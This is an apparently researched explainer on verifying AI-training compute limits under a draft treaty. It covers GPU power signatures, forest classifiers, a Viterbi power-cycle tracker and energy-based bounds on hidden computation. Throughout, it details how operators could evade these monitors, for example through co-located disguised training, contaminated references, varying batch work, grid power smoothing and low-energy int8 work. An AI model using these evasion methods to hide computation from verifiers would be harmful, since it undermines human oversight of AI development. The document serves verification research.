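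If the recordings used to fit the forest include training, the forest learns to treat training as normal. When full fine-tuning made up 7% of those recordings, the forest missed a separate full fine-tuning run completely but still flagged LoRA every time. Training had to make up 60% of the recordings before the forest missed the co-located run that was hardest to hide.

This second effect is also a problem for honest operators. The draft treaty described earlier would allow some training with approval, and Scher and Thiergart give GPT-2 training as an example of a workload that could have its own approved signature. If the reference contains approved training, the forest may accept forbidden training of the same kind. A signature check is therefore best suited to GPUs with no declared training. On other GPUs, the verifier would need a way to tell one training run from another, for instance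 by rerunning part of the declared work.

### Testing a quiet monitor

A verifier can expose some silent failures with a positive control, giving the monitor known training and confirming that it raises an alarm. In Kimpson's tests, the working monitor flagged every window of ordinary training, while the silent monitor in the table flagged 0.17%, so one control run would have exposed the failure.

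But a monitor can catch an easy control and still miss disguised training. When training made up 5% of the threshold recordings, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the hardest co-located run entirely. Kimpson concludes that a control has to resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training would. The verifier therefore needs examples of disguised training to test the monitor, even if not to fit it, and can only test for disguises it has thought of. This removes part of the advantage that the signature check was meant to have over a classifier.

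### Golden warheads and witnessed recordings

Arms-control researchers face the same difficulty in verifying nuclear warheads. In *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, Yan and Glaser describe two ways to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead without revealing its design. The attribute approach tests for agreed properties, such as more than 2 kg of plutonium. The template approach compares the container's radiation with that of a reference warhead believed to be genuine, sometimes called the golden warhead. A signature check is closer to the template approach, while a classifier that looks for general signs of training is closer to the attribute approach. Specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat. According to Yan and Glaser, the most fundamental problem with templates is proving that the reference warhead is authentic,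 because a fake reference would make other fakes look real.

One solution is for inspectors to pick the reference at random from warheads deployed on missiles. Deployment is persuasive evidence that a warhead is real, because a state would weaken its own deterrent by putting fakes on its missiles. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) also relies on this kind of context to establish authenticity.

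Random selection would help less with GPUs than with warheads. A GPU picked at random from a working data centre might be secretly training a model, and its recording would then contaminate the reference. Inspectors can seal a warhead to make sure it stays the same object, but a GPU can switch programs in a fraction of a second, so the verifier has to know what it is running throughout the recording. Kimpson built his reference from honest runs that he made himself, so his experiment doesn't show how a verifier could get a reference from an operator that wants to cheat.

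Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors witness the recording with access to the code. To limit leaks, the inspectors might live on site and have restricted contact with their home country until the secrets they had seen were out of date, which could take months or a couple of years. Scher and Thiergart admit that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they are shown is the code that is running. Baker and colleagues instead propose recording the permitted work on the verifier's own hardware. This prevents the operator from contaminating the recordings, but the signatures have to carry over from the verifier's chips to the operator's, which an experiment on a single GPU cannot test.

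Reference recordings from a single visit would not be enough. Kimpson built small references from about four minutes of answer generation on one day. Checks against them flagged 29% of the same work on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the original run. Idle GPUs also varied, and the full check flagged 0.1% of idle windows on one day and 9% on the next. He recommends spreading the recordings over several sessions.

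A template also has to be stored, and it contains secrets. Kowitt and colleagues reduced this problem by building their instrument from about 500 simple analog components, which both sides can X-ray or take apart. It gives inspectors only particle counts from time windows agreed in advance. In a test, it distinguished highly enriched uranium, standing in for the genuine item, from a depleted uranium hoax. A GPU monitor would also have secrets to protect, since recordings of a GPU's electrical current can reveal a model's architecture. But the monitor has to compute 25 features and run them through 500 decision trees, which requires digital electronics that are much harder to inspect.

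### Other detectors on the same recordings

Kimpson also tested classifiers on his recordings, including Gargiulo and Kulp's ordinary and hardened forests. He rebuilt both forests from their published data, using his own features and his lower sampling rate.

| Work on the GPU | Ordinary forest: called training | Hardened forest: called training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 100% |
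| Generating answers | 0% | 0% |
| Reading prompts | 2.4% | 100% |
| Two co-located runs | 100% | 100% |
| Hardest co-located run | 0% | 100% |

Neither forest would be usable as it stands. Much of the disguised training in the hardened forest's data was mixed with inference, so the forest may have learned to flag some kinds of inference. Rebuilding the detector may also have made it less accurate, since it reached 91% on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings, compared with their 97%.

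A classifier did much better when Kimpson fitted it to recordings from the GPU it would monitor, including the declared work, ordinary training and disguises other than the one under test. It flagged all the co-located training and caught all 188 episodes. Its weakest result was 76%, on a run with altered timing. It raised three false alarms during half an hour of answer generation, while the signature check raised none, but half an hour is too short to rank the two. The classifier also raised no alarms during non-AI work, so its alarms are better evidence of what the GPU was doing. Much of the signature check's advantage over the published forests may therefore come from recording the declared work on the monitored chip, and a classifier can use those recordings too.

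*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, also fits its detector to examples of a single class of work, in this case language-model training. The detector classifies new work as language-model training if it falls close to those examples, and as something else if it falls far from them.

| Approach | Examples needed | What raises suspicion | What the evader has to do |
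|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Training and permitted work | Looking more like training than like permitted work | Cross the boundary between them |
| One-class model of training | Training | Resembling known training | Look different from known training |
| Signature check | Declared work | Differing from declared work | Look the same as declared work |

The one-class model of training is the easiest to evade when it is used to catch hidden training, because the evader only has to produce a sufficiently unusual reading. In the workshop study, even the undisguised training of an image model fell well outside the reference. The model is more useful when the operator has a reason to match it. An operator that declares an approved training run could use it to support the claim that its GPUs are training a language model, and the verifier could then check the size of the run by other means.

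### A small model and disguises that did not adapt

All the AI work in Kimpson's experiment used one model with 168 million weights, and the smallest model that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded was more than 20 times larger. With 30 bytes of memory traffic per weight and full memory speed, an H200 would take about a millisecond to run the optimizer update for a model as small as Kimpson's, compared with about 50 milliseconds for a model with 8 billion weights. A large model's signature could therefore look quite different, which could make it easier or harder to recognize. Some of the idle signature may come from the recording equipment. The recorder had no filter to remove frequencies too high for its sampling rate, and when the GPU was idle, interference from those frequencies may have been up to 13 times as strong as the real signal.

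A commercial data centre would have far more to declare, because it might serve dozens of models to a number of users that changes from minute to minute, and its engineers update the software often. The verifier would have to record all of this. Each addition widens the range of readings that count as normal, and the gap between normal and abnormal readings was already narrow with just one model. Kimpson did not measure how much the size and cost of the reference would grow as an operator declared more workloads.

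Kimpson also fixed his disguises in advance. An operator with white-box access could score its own attempts against the forest and keep adjusting them, starting from the co-located run that came closest to passing. Kimpson does not report how much the disguises slowed training, so it is unclear how much compute that extra effort would take.

The recordings contained no diluted LoRA either, the disguise that did best against both earlier detectors. The three-second delay suggests that the forest can flag a window when roughly a fifth of it is training, but the optimizer update in diluted LoRA takes up only about 1%. The signature check uses features similar to the ones in Gargiulo and Kulp's forest and has no separate rule for brief dips in the current, so it could miss the update, as their forest often did.

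## The repeating training cycle in a data centre's power draw

The detectors described so far need a reading from every GPU. A single meter on a data centre's supply cannot distinguish one chip from another, but a large training run makes thousands of chips do the same work at the same time, so their combined power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues published a study of how well a meter could detect this rhythm and what an operator would lose by hiding it. They had no recordings from a real facility, so all their detection rates come from simulated power readings.

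### Why training pulses and inference does not

No GPU can begin the next training step until all of them have exchanged gradients, so they all pause together. During the pause, a GPU's power draw can fall from close to its maximum to close to idle. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) shows this with readings from a production run. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on a new rack power supply, reports an 80% drop for an H100.

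Suppose 10,000 GPUs each reduce their power draw by 300 W. If they all do so together, the facility's power falls by 3 MW. If they do so at unrelated times, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically fluctuates by only about √10,000 = 100 times one GPU's swing, or 30 kW.

Inference servers mostly work independently, so their fluctuations cancel in this way. Each server has its own rhythm, because it makes one pass through the model for every new token. But serving software adds new requests and removes finished ones at every pass, so the work per pass keeps changing, and new prompts arrive at random. As a result, the fluctuations spread over a wide band of frequencies instead of concentrating at one.

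### The simulated data centre

Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training power from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), a study of grid stability. In each cycle, power stays high for 55–80% of the time and then drops by about 30%. Each run goes through between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles per second (Hz). One main training run uses 90% of the AI power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs share the rest. To simulate an honest operator, Kimpson and colleagues replaced the main run with inference and kept the eight small jobs.

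They also made the frequency of the training cycle drift, because real runs speed up and slow down. One overheated GPU or congested network link holds up all the other GPUs, which can slow a run by tens of percent for anything from tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes shift the speed by another 1–2% over a day. A detector tuned to a fixed frequency can therefore miss the cycle.

### Following a line that moves

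The tracker starts from a spectrogram, which shows how strongly a signal fluctuates at each frequency as time passes. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, spaced 0.0625 Hz apart. For frequency k in frame j, it computes the contrast

L(k, j) = ln(strength at frequency k / median strength across the band in frame j).

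A contrast of 2.5 means that the frequency is about 12 times as strong as the median. Training produces a bright line across the spectrogram, which bends when the cadence changes. The tracker looks for the path with the highest score

V = (1/N) × [Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|],

where N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the path's position in frame j, and λ is 1. The path earns the contrast of every point it passes through and pays 1 for each step of 0.0625 Hz.

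Here is an invented example with four frames and three frequencies.

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 Hz | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.94 Hz | 0.1 | 0.5 | **2.4** | **2.5** |
| 0.88 Hz | **2.5** | **2.2** | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The best path, in bold, moves up one step after the second frame. Its total is 9.6, minus a penalty of 1, so it scores 8.6 / 4 = 2.15. The best path that stays at one frequency scores 5.5 / 4 ≈ 1.38.

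A full spectrogram has 23³⁶ possible paths, or about 10⁴⁹. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without checking them all. In each frame it keeps only the best path to each frequency, since a worse path to the same point cannot be part of the best full path. This takes fewer than 20,000 comparisons. Engineers developed the method to follow ships by passive sonar, and astronomers now use it to search for gravitational waves from neutron stars.

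The tracker always finds a best path, even in noise. One simulated stretch of inference scored 0.73. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold at about 0.91, so that 1% of the traces without a main training run exceeded it. They compared the tracker with two tests that look for a fixed frequency.

| Drift in the cadence | Viterbi tracker | Spectral matched filter | Multitaper F-test |
|---|---|---|---|
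| None | 100% | 98% | 3% or less |
| 0.1 Hz | 100% | 59% | 3% or less |
| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% | 3% or less |

The matched filter looks for a tall peak in segments of about 51 seconds, but a line whose frequency drifts is spread too widely to form one. The F-test requires a strictly regular rhythm, so ordinary variation between steps makes it fail. The tracker detected 96% of training even with a drift of 1.5 Hz, far more than an honest run is likely to have. An approximate upper limit on the detection rate, computed from the average spectra of both kinds of load, was 100%, so a better detector could gain at most four percentage points against an operator that isn't hiding.

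### What the meter has to measure

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Averaging over one second hides a one-second cycle, because every reading covers one full cycle and comes out the same. Detection fell to 32% with one-second averaging and to 33% with only one reading a second.

Two readings a second are enough only if the meter doesn't filter out high frequencies. At that rate, it can directly capture only cycles slower than 1 Hz. Faster cycles show up at a false, lower frequency, where the tracker still finds them. A meter that filters out these faster cycles would need about 3.4 readings a second.

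The meters that operators already have may be too slow to show the training cycle. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data centre with 83,000 GB200 GPUs, where the rack power supplies report one-second averages. Grid companies have faster instruments. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) traces swings of 10–15 MW to a data centre rated at 100 MW, using substation measurements at 60 values a second. A verifier might therefore get suitable readings without entering the building.

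Their measurements also suggest that the tracker's band starts too high. Over about a year, the data centre's power cycled at 0.7 Hz, 0.4 Hz and, most often, 0.2 Hz, which is below the tracker's lower limit of 0.3 Hz. Mishra and colleagues do not say whether the data centre was training models. But Choukse and colleagues report that the cycles of training jobs can last tens of seconds, depending on their scale, so the runs that matter most to a treaty could cycle too slowly for the tracker to detect.

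A slow cycle with abrupt changes also produces weaker lines at multiples of its frequency, and the tracker might find one of those. The verifier could also use longer frames to search lower frequencies. Kimpson and colleagues tested neither approach.

### One effective evasion class out of eight

Kimpson and colleagues tested the tracker against eight classes of white-box evasion, with 46 settings in total and 200 five-minute traces per setting. In 43 of the settings, the tracker caught at least 95% of the traces.

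| Class of evasion | Lowest detection rate | Extra time per training token |
|---|---|---|
| Varying work per iteration | 45% | None |
| Irregular timing | 76% | 159% |
| Drifting cadence | 97% | 356% at one setting |
| Phase slip, relocated cadence, harmonic smoothing, shape filling, dilution | 100% | Mostly not measured |

The slowdowns were measured on a single A100, for four of the eight classes. Irregular timing and drift cause large slowdowns because they leave the GPU idle, whereas varying the work keeps it busy. Work variation hid 88% of the traces from the fixed-frequency tests without any slowdown, but it evaded the tracker only when the variation was extreme.

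A second form of work variation, tested separately, hid 73% of five-minute windows. Kimpson and colleagues recovered a little of the lost detection by combining the evidence from all paths instead of using only the best one. On new traces, this raised detection from 45% to 61% for the first form and from 28% to 36% for the second.

### A day of observation

Over a longer period, the verifier can combine many windows. For each five-minute window, Kimpson and colleagues computed p, approximately the share of 5,000 simulated windows without a main training run that scored at least as high. They converted it into a multiplier

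e = 1 / (2√p)

and raised an alarm when the running product of the multipliers passed 1,000. A window in the top 1% multiplies the total by 5, while a middling window, with p = 0.5, multiplies it by 0.71. On average the multiplier is 1 when there is nothing to find. If the windows are independent, at most one innocent facility in 1,000 will therefore ever trigger the alarm, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated innocent days, the test raised three false alarms.

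| | First form | Second form |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |
| Extra compute to reach the same loss | 267% | 93% |

The 87% detection rate, with 26 of the 200 simulated runs missed, seems surprisingly low given the number of windows in a day. If each of the 288 windows had an independent 27% chance of detection, about 78 would be flagged, compared with about three at an innocent facility. The chance of no flag at all would be 0.73²⁸⁸, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰.

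They escaped because each run kept the same cadence and the same background jobs all day. The 27% is an average over runs that differ greatly. In one part of the cadence range, the tracker flagged only 1–7% of a run's windows, and for 15 of the 200 runs it flagged 2% or less. At 2%, a run gets about six flags a day. A verifier that counted flags would need a threshold of about ten a day to keep its false-alarm rate near 0.1%, and such a run would reach ten on only about 7% of days. Running the product test for longer would hardly help, because for 25 of the 26 runs the product did not grow on average, so the test would never flag them.

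The 13% is also an average over randomly chosen cadences, and an operator that knew the detector would not choose at random. The detector does poorly on about 40% of the simulated range, or roughly 80 of the 200 runs. If all 26 escapes came from that part, an operator that aimed for it would escape about a third of the time. It could improve its odds further by testing its own schedule against the detector first. But a real cadence drifts during the day, which might move a run out of that part of the range.

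### The cost in learning

Varying the work does not slow the GPU, but it makes training less efficient. Some weight updates use far more text than others, and the benefit of extra text in one update diminishes. McCandlish and colleagues modelled this in 2018. In their model, an update on a batch of size B makes a fraction

h(B) = B / (B + B_noise)

of the progress that an update on unlimited data would make, where B_noise depends on the model and the data. In the experiment by Kimpson and colleagues, B_noise was about 1.75 times the ordinary batch. An update on eight times as much text would then make only about 2.3 times as much progress.

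They measured the loss of efficiency by training a language model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens of educational web text, using one A100. The ordinary and disguised runs used the same text in the same order and differed only in how much of it went into each update. They trained three models per schedule with different random seeds, and checked how many tokens ordinary training needed to reach the disguised run's final prediction error. A figure of 93% means that ordinary training needed about 207 million tokens instead of 400 million, and 267% means it needed about 109 million.

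These are the two ends of the published range of 93–267%, but an informed operator would have no reason to accept the upper end, because the second form of work variation hides more windows and needs less extra compute. Kimpson and colleagues also tried other optimizer settings for both the ordinary and the disguised training, which reduced the extra compute for the second form to 81% (±5 percentage points). The relevant compute multiplier is therefore about 1.8 to 1.9, at least for this small model.

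By the 6N rule, each run took about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the lower threshold in the draft treaty described earlier is about 140,000 times higher. The formula is a rough guide at best, since it predicted a compute overhead of 163% for the first form and the measured figure was 267%. It implies that uneven updates add less overhead when the ordinary batch is small compared with B_noise. Frontier developers might therefore lose less than 81%, but only larger experiments can show how much.

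### Power smoothing for the grid

Grid companies have their own reasons to want the training cycle removed. Power lines and generators have natural frequencies at which repeated small disturbances can build up. In 2019, a steam turbine in Florida set off a 200 MW oscillation at 0.25 Hz that reached New England at 50 MW and lasted 18 minutes, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026).

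*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that Southern Company, a utility in the south-eastern United States, now limits a data centre's periodic power swings to 10 MW at any frequency between 0.1 and 5 Hz. Southern Company's *Emerging Performance Requirements from a Utility Perspective* (Fuller, 2026) explains that the grid's own oscillations fall in this range. The range also includes the tracker's whole band. A facility whose GPUs draw 1 GW and drop by 30% in every cycle would have to remove more than 90% of the swing to comply.

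Hardware that smooths out these swings is already on the market. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes rack power supplies with capacitors that store 65 joules per GPU. The capacitors charge while the GPUs draw little power and discharge while the GPUs draw a lot. In a test during language model training, the power supplies largely eliminated the variations in power drawn from the grid and cut peak demand by 30%.

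That amount of storage suits a cycle of about a second. A GPU that draws 1,000 W and drops to 700 W for the last 0.3 seconds of each second averages 910 W. To keep the supply steady, the capacitors must absorb 210 W for 0.3 seconds, or 63 joules. A five-second cycle of the same shape would need 315 joules. For slower changes, *EasyRider* describes a prototype that spreads an 80% drop over tens of seconds. Large batteries could also help, although *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) calls the control needed for high performance an open challenge. Mohammadi, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing*, propose using batteries for slow changes and supercapacitors for fast ones.

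Operators can also smooth the power without storage, by making GPUs use energy when they would otherwise be idle. NVIDIA's GB200 can hold its power above a set minimum. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, this raised energy use by 10.5%, and they note that swings of at least 20% of the GPU's rated power can remain. They expect the feature to last reasonably well over a GPU's typical five-year life, but Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts the service life of built-in smoothing at only one or two years. Oracle instead uses software that fills the gaps with extra computation. Ardestani and colleagues report that similar software on a region-scale Meta training cluster removed the training pulses completely and slowed training by less than 3%.

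Meta's result seriously challenges the claim that hiding training requires a large overhead. If the tracker cannot find training under this kind of smoothing, an operator can hide it with an overhead of less than 3% instead of 81–93%, and can truthfully say that the grid company asked for the smoothing. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a related class, shape filling, and the tracker caught every trace. The two results may be compatible, because a power swing too small to cause problems for the grid can still be detectable when background noise is low. Testing the tracker on smoothed power from a real facility would settle the question, but neither team did this.

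Kimpson and colleagues suggest countering energy storage by putting a meter between the store and the GPUs, or on the store itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training cycle. If the store is inside the rack, the verifier has to measure there too, and a single meter for the building is no longer enough. Moving the meter does not help against filler computation, which keeps the GPU's own power steady. The verifier would have to look for faster patterns in the chip's supply current, such as the one produced by the optimizer update.

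### Training without a beat, and other loads with one

The tracker depends on all the GPUs staying synchronized. In asynchronous training, GPUs update the model without waiting for one another, so their power swings would partly cancel, as they do in inference. Choukse and colleagues note that asynchronous training can make the model less accurate and the process less reliable, but they urge developers to explore less synchronized methods because these would put less strain on the grid. If that research succeeds, the signature will weaken even at facilities that aren't trying to hide their training. Kimpson and colleagues did not test fully asynchronous training, but they simulated a loosely synchronized run whose cadence drifted and slipped. Three classifiers built on features of the power trace detected it 47%, 59% and 100% of the time.

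The same classifiers also labelled each of five kinds of non-training load as training in at least 97% of cases. One was inference with requests arriving at regular intervals, and another was a power controller that switched back and forth. Kimpson and colleagues measured a similar cycle in an A100, whose own power management made its power draw fluctuate at 0.31–0.45 Hz. Across thousands of GPUs these fluctuations should mostly cancel, but a company that runs a large batch of test questions through a model could produce a synchronized cycle without any training.

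Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of the frequencies their instruments produce, and discard signals that match. A verifier could make a similar list for each data centre, but an operator that knew the list could make its training cycle repeat at one of those frequencies. An alarm from the tracker is therefore a reason to look more closely at a facility, using evidence from the chips or the declared work.

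### The missing recordings

Models of data-centre power draw are hard to check against measurements. Ko and Zhu based their model of training power draw on published figures and found that it resembled public power traces, but they could not test it against a large facility because the measurements are not public. At a question session held by NASPI (2026), a North American group that works on grid measurement, attendees called data-centre waveforms "very hard to come by". In a review of 160 documents on how data centres respond to faults, Cheerla and Yogarathnam found no model of a specific data centre that had successfully predicted a measured grid disturbance it had not been fitted to.

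The inference half of the simulation is less certain, because Kimpson and colleagues built it themselves and did not compare it with recordings. They made inference fluctuate strongly, as if the whole facility were one large server, to make training harder to detect. Real inference on thousands of independent servers would be much steadier. Steadier inference may not help the verifier, because the score measures contrast with the surrounding frequencies. Against a quieter background, the small training and fine-tuning jobs that an honest operator is allowed to run would stand out more, and the verifier would have to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms.

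Kimpson and colleagues plan to use an external meter to record the power draw of real training on many GPUs, but they do not yet have the hardware. Their single A100 is not a substitute because it does not have to wait for other GPUs, so its power draw varied by only about 0.4% over the training cycle.

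## How much hidden computation an energy reading allows

A limit on training compute covers both how much work a GPU does and what kind. Energy seems a natural measure of the amount because every operation uses some, and Rahman and Tajdari call it a fundamental constraint on training. If each operation always took the same energy, a verifier could measure a GPU's consumption, subtract what the declared work needs and treat the rest as hidden computation.

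The energy per operation varies with choices that the operator makes. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson and colleagues, October 2026, revised November) calculates how much hidden computation fits within that variation. In the worst case, an NVIDIA A100 could hide 1.16 times as much computation as it can do at full speed in its declared number format. With more checks and assumptions the figure falls to 0.059, but one of those checks is not yet possible.

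### Why the energy per operation varies

A transistor uses energy mainly when it switches. The standard formula for a chip's power is therefore

P = αCV²f + P_static,

where C is the total capacitance of the circuits (how much charge they store per volt), α is the fraction of it that switches in each clock cycle, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. P_static is the power the chip draws even when nothing switches. If the chip completes N operations per cycle, it performs F = Nf operations a second. Replacing f with F/N gives the equation introduced earlier:

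P = rF + P₀, where r = αCV²/N.

As before, r is the energy per operation and P₀ is the overhead, which includes P_static. The clock frequency cancels out of r because a faster clock raises the power and the number of operations per second in the same proportion. A faster clock still raises r indirectly, because it needs a higher voltage.

Kimpson and colleagues measured r by multiplying two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices on an A100. This takes 2 × 2,048³ (about 17 billion) operations whatever the matrices contain, so dividing the energy used by that number gives the energy per operation. They tried 60 combinations of number format, values and data location.

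| What the operator can change | Why it affects the energy | Largest effect on r |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Shorter numbers need smaller circuits, and the chip processes more of them per cycle | 13.5 times |
| Values | Few transistors switch if successive numbers have the same bits | 1.88 times |
| Data location | Fetching data from more distant memory takes more energy | 1.04 times |
| Supply voltage | Energy grows with the square of the voltage | About 1.5 times (estimate) |

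The combination that used the least energy was 8-bit integers that were all zero, at 0.786 picojoules (pJ) per operation. The one that used the most was 32-bit floating-point numbers chosen to switch as many bits as possible, at 19.5 pJ, about 25 times as much. A verifier can therefore infer very little about the amount of computation from a meter reading without also knowing the number format.

Other measurements confirm that a GPU's power draw depends on the values it processes. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024), in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, changed the power of an A100 by up to 38% by changing the numbers in the matrices, while the running time stayed the same to within about a microsecond. They found similar trends on a V100 and an H100. The effect can be larger for 64-bit numbers. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites a measurement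 from *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) in which an A100 drew 67% more power with random values than with fixed ones. The A100 also ran about 4% slower with random values, so each operation took roughly 74% more energy.

Gregersen and colleagues suggest that developers could use this effect to cut their electricity consumption. An honest operator might therefore have a good reason to make its declared work use unusually little energy per operation, so a verifier could not treat a low figure as suspicious in itself.

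Data location made little difference in these tests because a large matrix multiplication uses each number many times after fetching it. Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger effect for work limited by memory bandwidth, such as generating answers for a few users. The range for a real inference server could therefore be wider than the one they measured.

Kimpson and colleagues could not measure the effect of voltage because they could not set the clock on the cluster they used. Their factor of 1.5 assumes that the voltage can move about 10% either way from 1 volt, since (1.1/0.9)² ≈ 1.5. *GreenLLM* (2025), a study of energy-efficient inference, varied the clock of an A100 while it processed prompts. The energy for the same work was lowest at about 0.9–1.0 GHz. It rose above about 1.1–1.2 GHz, and also at much lower clocks, where the work takes longer and the overhead adds up. Kimpson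 and colleagues made their measurements at 1.34–1.41 GHz, so an operator that slowed the clock could probably compute with less energy than they found.

### Deriving the bound

Suppose a verifier measures the total energy a GPU uses over T seconds. The verifier trusts the meter, knows how many operations the operator declared and in which number format, and knows that the GPU performed them. The hidden-compute bound, β, is the largest amount of additional computation consistent with the reading.

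| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| F_max | Peak speed in the declared format | 312 trillion operations per second |
| h | Declared operations, as a fraction of F_max × T | Chosen by the operator |
| r_high, r_low | Highest and lowest energy per declared operation | 2.19 and 1.10 pJ |
| r_hidden | Lowest energy per hidden operation | 0.51 pJ |
| ΔP₀ | Difference between the highest and lowest overhead | 41.2 W |
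| γ | Peak speed in the hidden work's format, divided by F_max | 2 |

The verifier cannot accuse the operator unless the total is higher than honest work could explain. Honest work can use as much as r_high for every declared operation, plus the highest overhead. An operator that does the same work at r_low per operation, with the lowest overhead, stays below this limit by

(r_high − r_low) × hF_maxT + ΔP₀T.

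It can spend that energy on hidden operations at r_hidden each. Dividing by r_hidden gives the number of hidden operations, and dividing again by F_maxT expresses this number as a fraction of the GPU's capacity in the declared format. The result is sh + b, where

s = (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden and b = ΔP₀ / (r_hidden × F_max).

The slope s is the number of operations the operator can hide for each declared operation. The constant b is the number the operator can hide in the overhead alone, even on a GPU with no declared work.

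Hidden work also needs time. The declared work takes up at least a fraction h of the period, which leaves 1 − h. In that time the GPU can perform hidden operations at γ times the declared-format speed, so they cannot exceed (1 − h)γ. Both limits apply, and the bound is the smaller one:

β(h) = min[sh + b, (1 − h)γ].

More declared work provides more cover but leaves less time. The operator chooses h, so a verifier has to assume the value that allows the most hidden work. This is where the two limits are equal. Setting sh + b = (1 − h)γ gives

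h = (γ − b) / (s + γ), and there β = γ(s + b) / (s + γ).

(If b is larger than γ, time is the only limit and the maximum is γ, at h = 0.)

The derivation uses only the total energy. r and P₀ could change at any moment within their ranges, so the shape of the power curve gives no further information about the total number of operations. A regular cadence can still help identify the kind of work. In practice the operator cannot change everything freely, and Kimpson and colleagues think a verifier that modelled those limits could learn more from the curve.

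### The A100 in numbers

In the A100 case, the operator declares work in 16-bit floating-point numbers (fp16) and does its hidden work in 8-bit integers (int8), which the A100 processes at up to 624 trillion operations per second. The range of 1.10–2.19 pJ comes from the fp16 combinations in the matrix test.

To estimate the overhead, Kimpson and colleagues took 25 power readings of an idle GPU. The readings ranged from 62.9 W when the GPU was cold to 96.2 W just after a heavy load. Allowing 5% for meter error widens the range to 59.8–101.0 W, a difference of 41.2 W.

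To find the energy per hidden operation, they added increasing amounts of int8 work to otherwise identical ten-second periods and measured how fast the total energy rose. This leaves out the power that the GPU would have drawn anyway. The slope was 0.53 pJ, and they used the lower end of its uncertainty range, 0.51 pJ. Then

s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 W / (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) ≈ 0.26

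β = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16, at h ≈ 0.42.

The bound depends strongly on how busy the GPU is with declared work.

| Declared work, h | Limit from energy | Limit from time | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A GPU that spends nearly all its time on declared work has almost no capacity left for hidden computation, regardless of its energy reading. But a verifier could hardly require this, because real programs rarely come close to a GPU's published peak speed. Even in Kimpson and colleagues' simple matrix test, the A100 reached only 247 trillion fp16 operations per second, or 79% of its published peak.

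At the worst point, h = 0.42, the GPU performs about 131 trillion declared operations per second, and the same meter reading has two very different explanations.

| Average power | Honest run with expensive operations | Run with hidden work |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work | 287.5 W | 144.4 W |
| Overhead | 101.0 W | 59.8 W |
| Hidden work | 0 W | 184.3 W |
| Total | 388.5 W | 388.5 W |

At 0.51 pJ each, 184.3 W can power 361 trillion hidden int8 operations per second, which is 1.16 times the GPU's peak in the declared format. The GPU can perform this many because int8 runs twice as fast. In the 58% of the time that the declared work leaves free, it can perform 0.58 × 624 ≈ 361 trillion operations per second, averaged over the whole period. β can therefore exceed one without the GPU exceeding its physical limits, because β is measured relative to the peak of the slower format.

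An int8 operation is also less useful for training a model. Kimpson and colleagues do not consider int8 a viable format for training a frontier model from scratch. If the hidden work has to use fp16, γ falls to 1, the energy per hidden operation rises to 0.76 pJ, and β falls to 0.66.

This restriction may not hold on newer chips. DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplication for its V3 model, released in December 2024, in an 8-bit floating-point format that the A100 does not support. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured 1,930 trillion operations per second on a B200 in fp16, 3,851 trillion in 8-bit floating point and 7,700 trillion in 4-bit floating point. If the hidden work ran in 4-bit and the declared work in fp16, γ would be about 4. With the A100's other values, β would be 1.56. The energy per operation on a B200 is certainly different, though, and nobody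 has published a bound for it.

Voltage could also raise the bound. If slowing the clock cut both r_low and r_hidden by the full estimated factor of 1.5, the formula would give about 1.5 instead of 1.16. The true increase would be smaller, because fewer operations fit into the period at a slower clock.

### A schedule that the meter accepted

The figure of 1.16 assumes the best case for the operator: the declared work and the hidden work each need as little energy as possible, and the overhead is as low as possible. There may be no real schedule that combines all three. A verifier can safely rely on the bound because it never understates the hidden work within the measured ranges, but it may overstate how much work an operator could actually hide.

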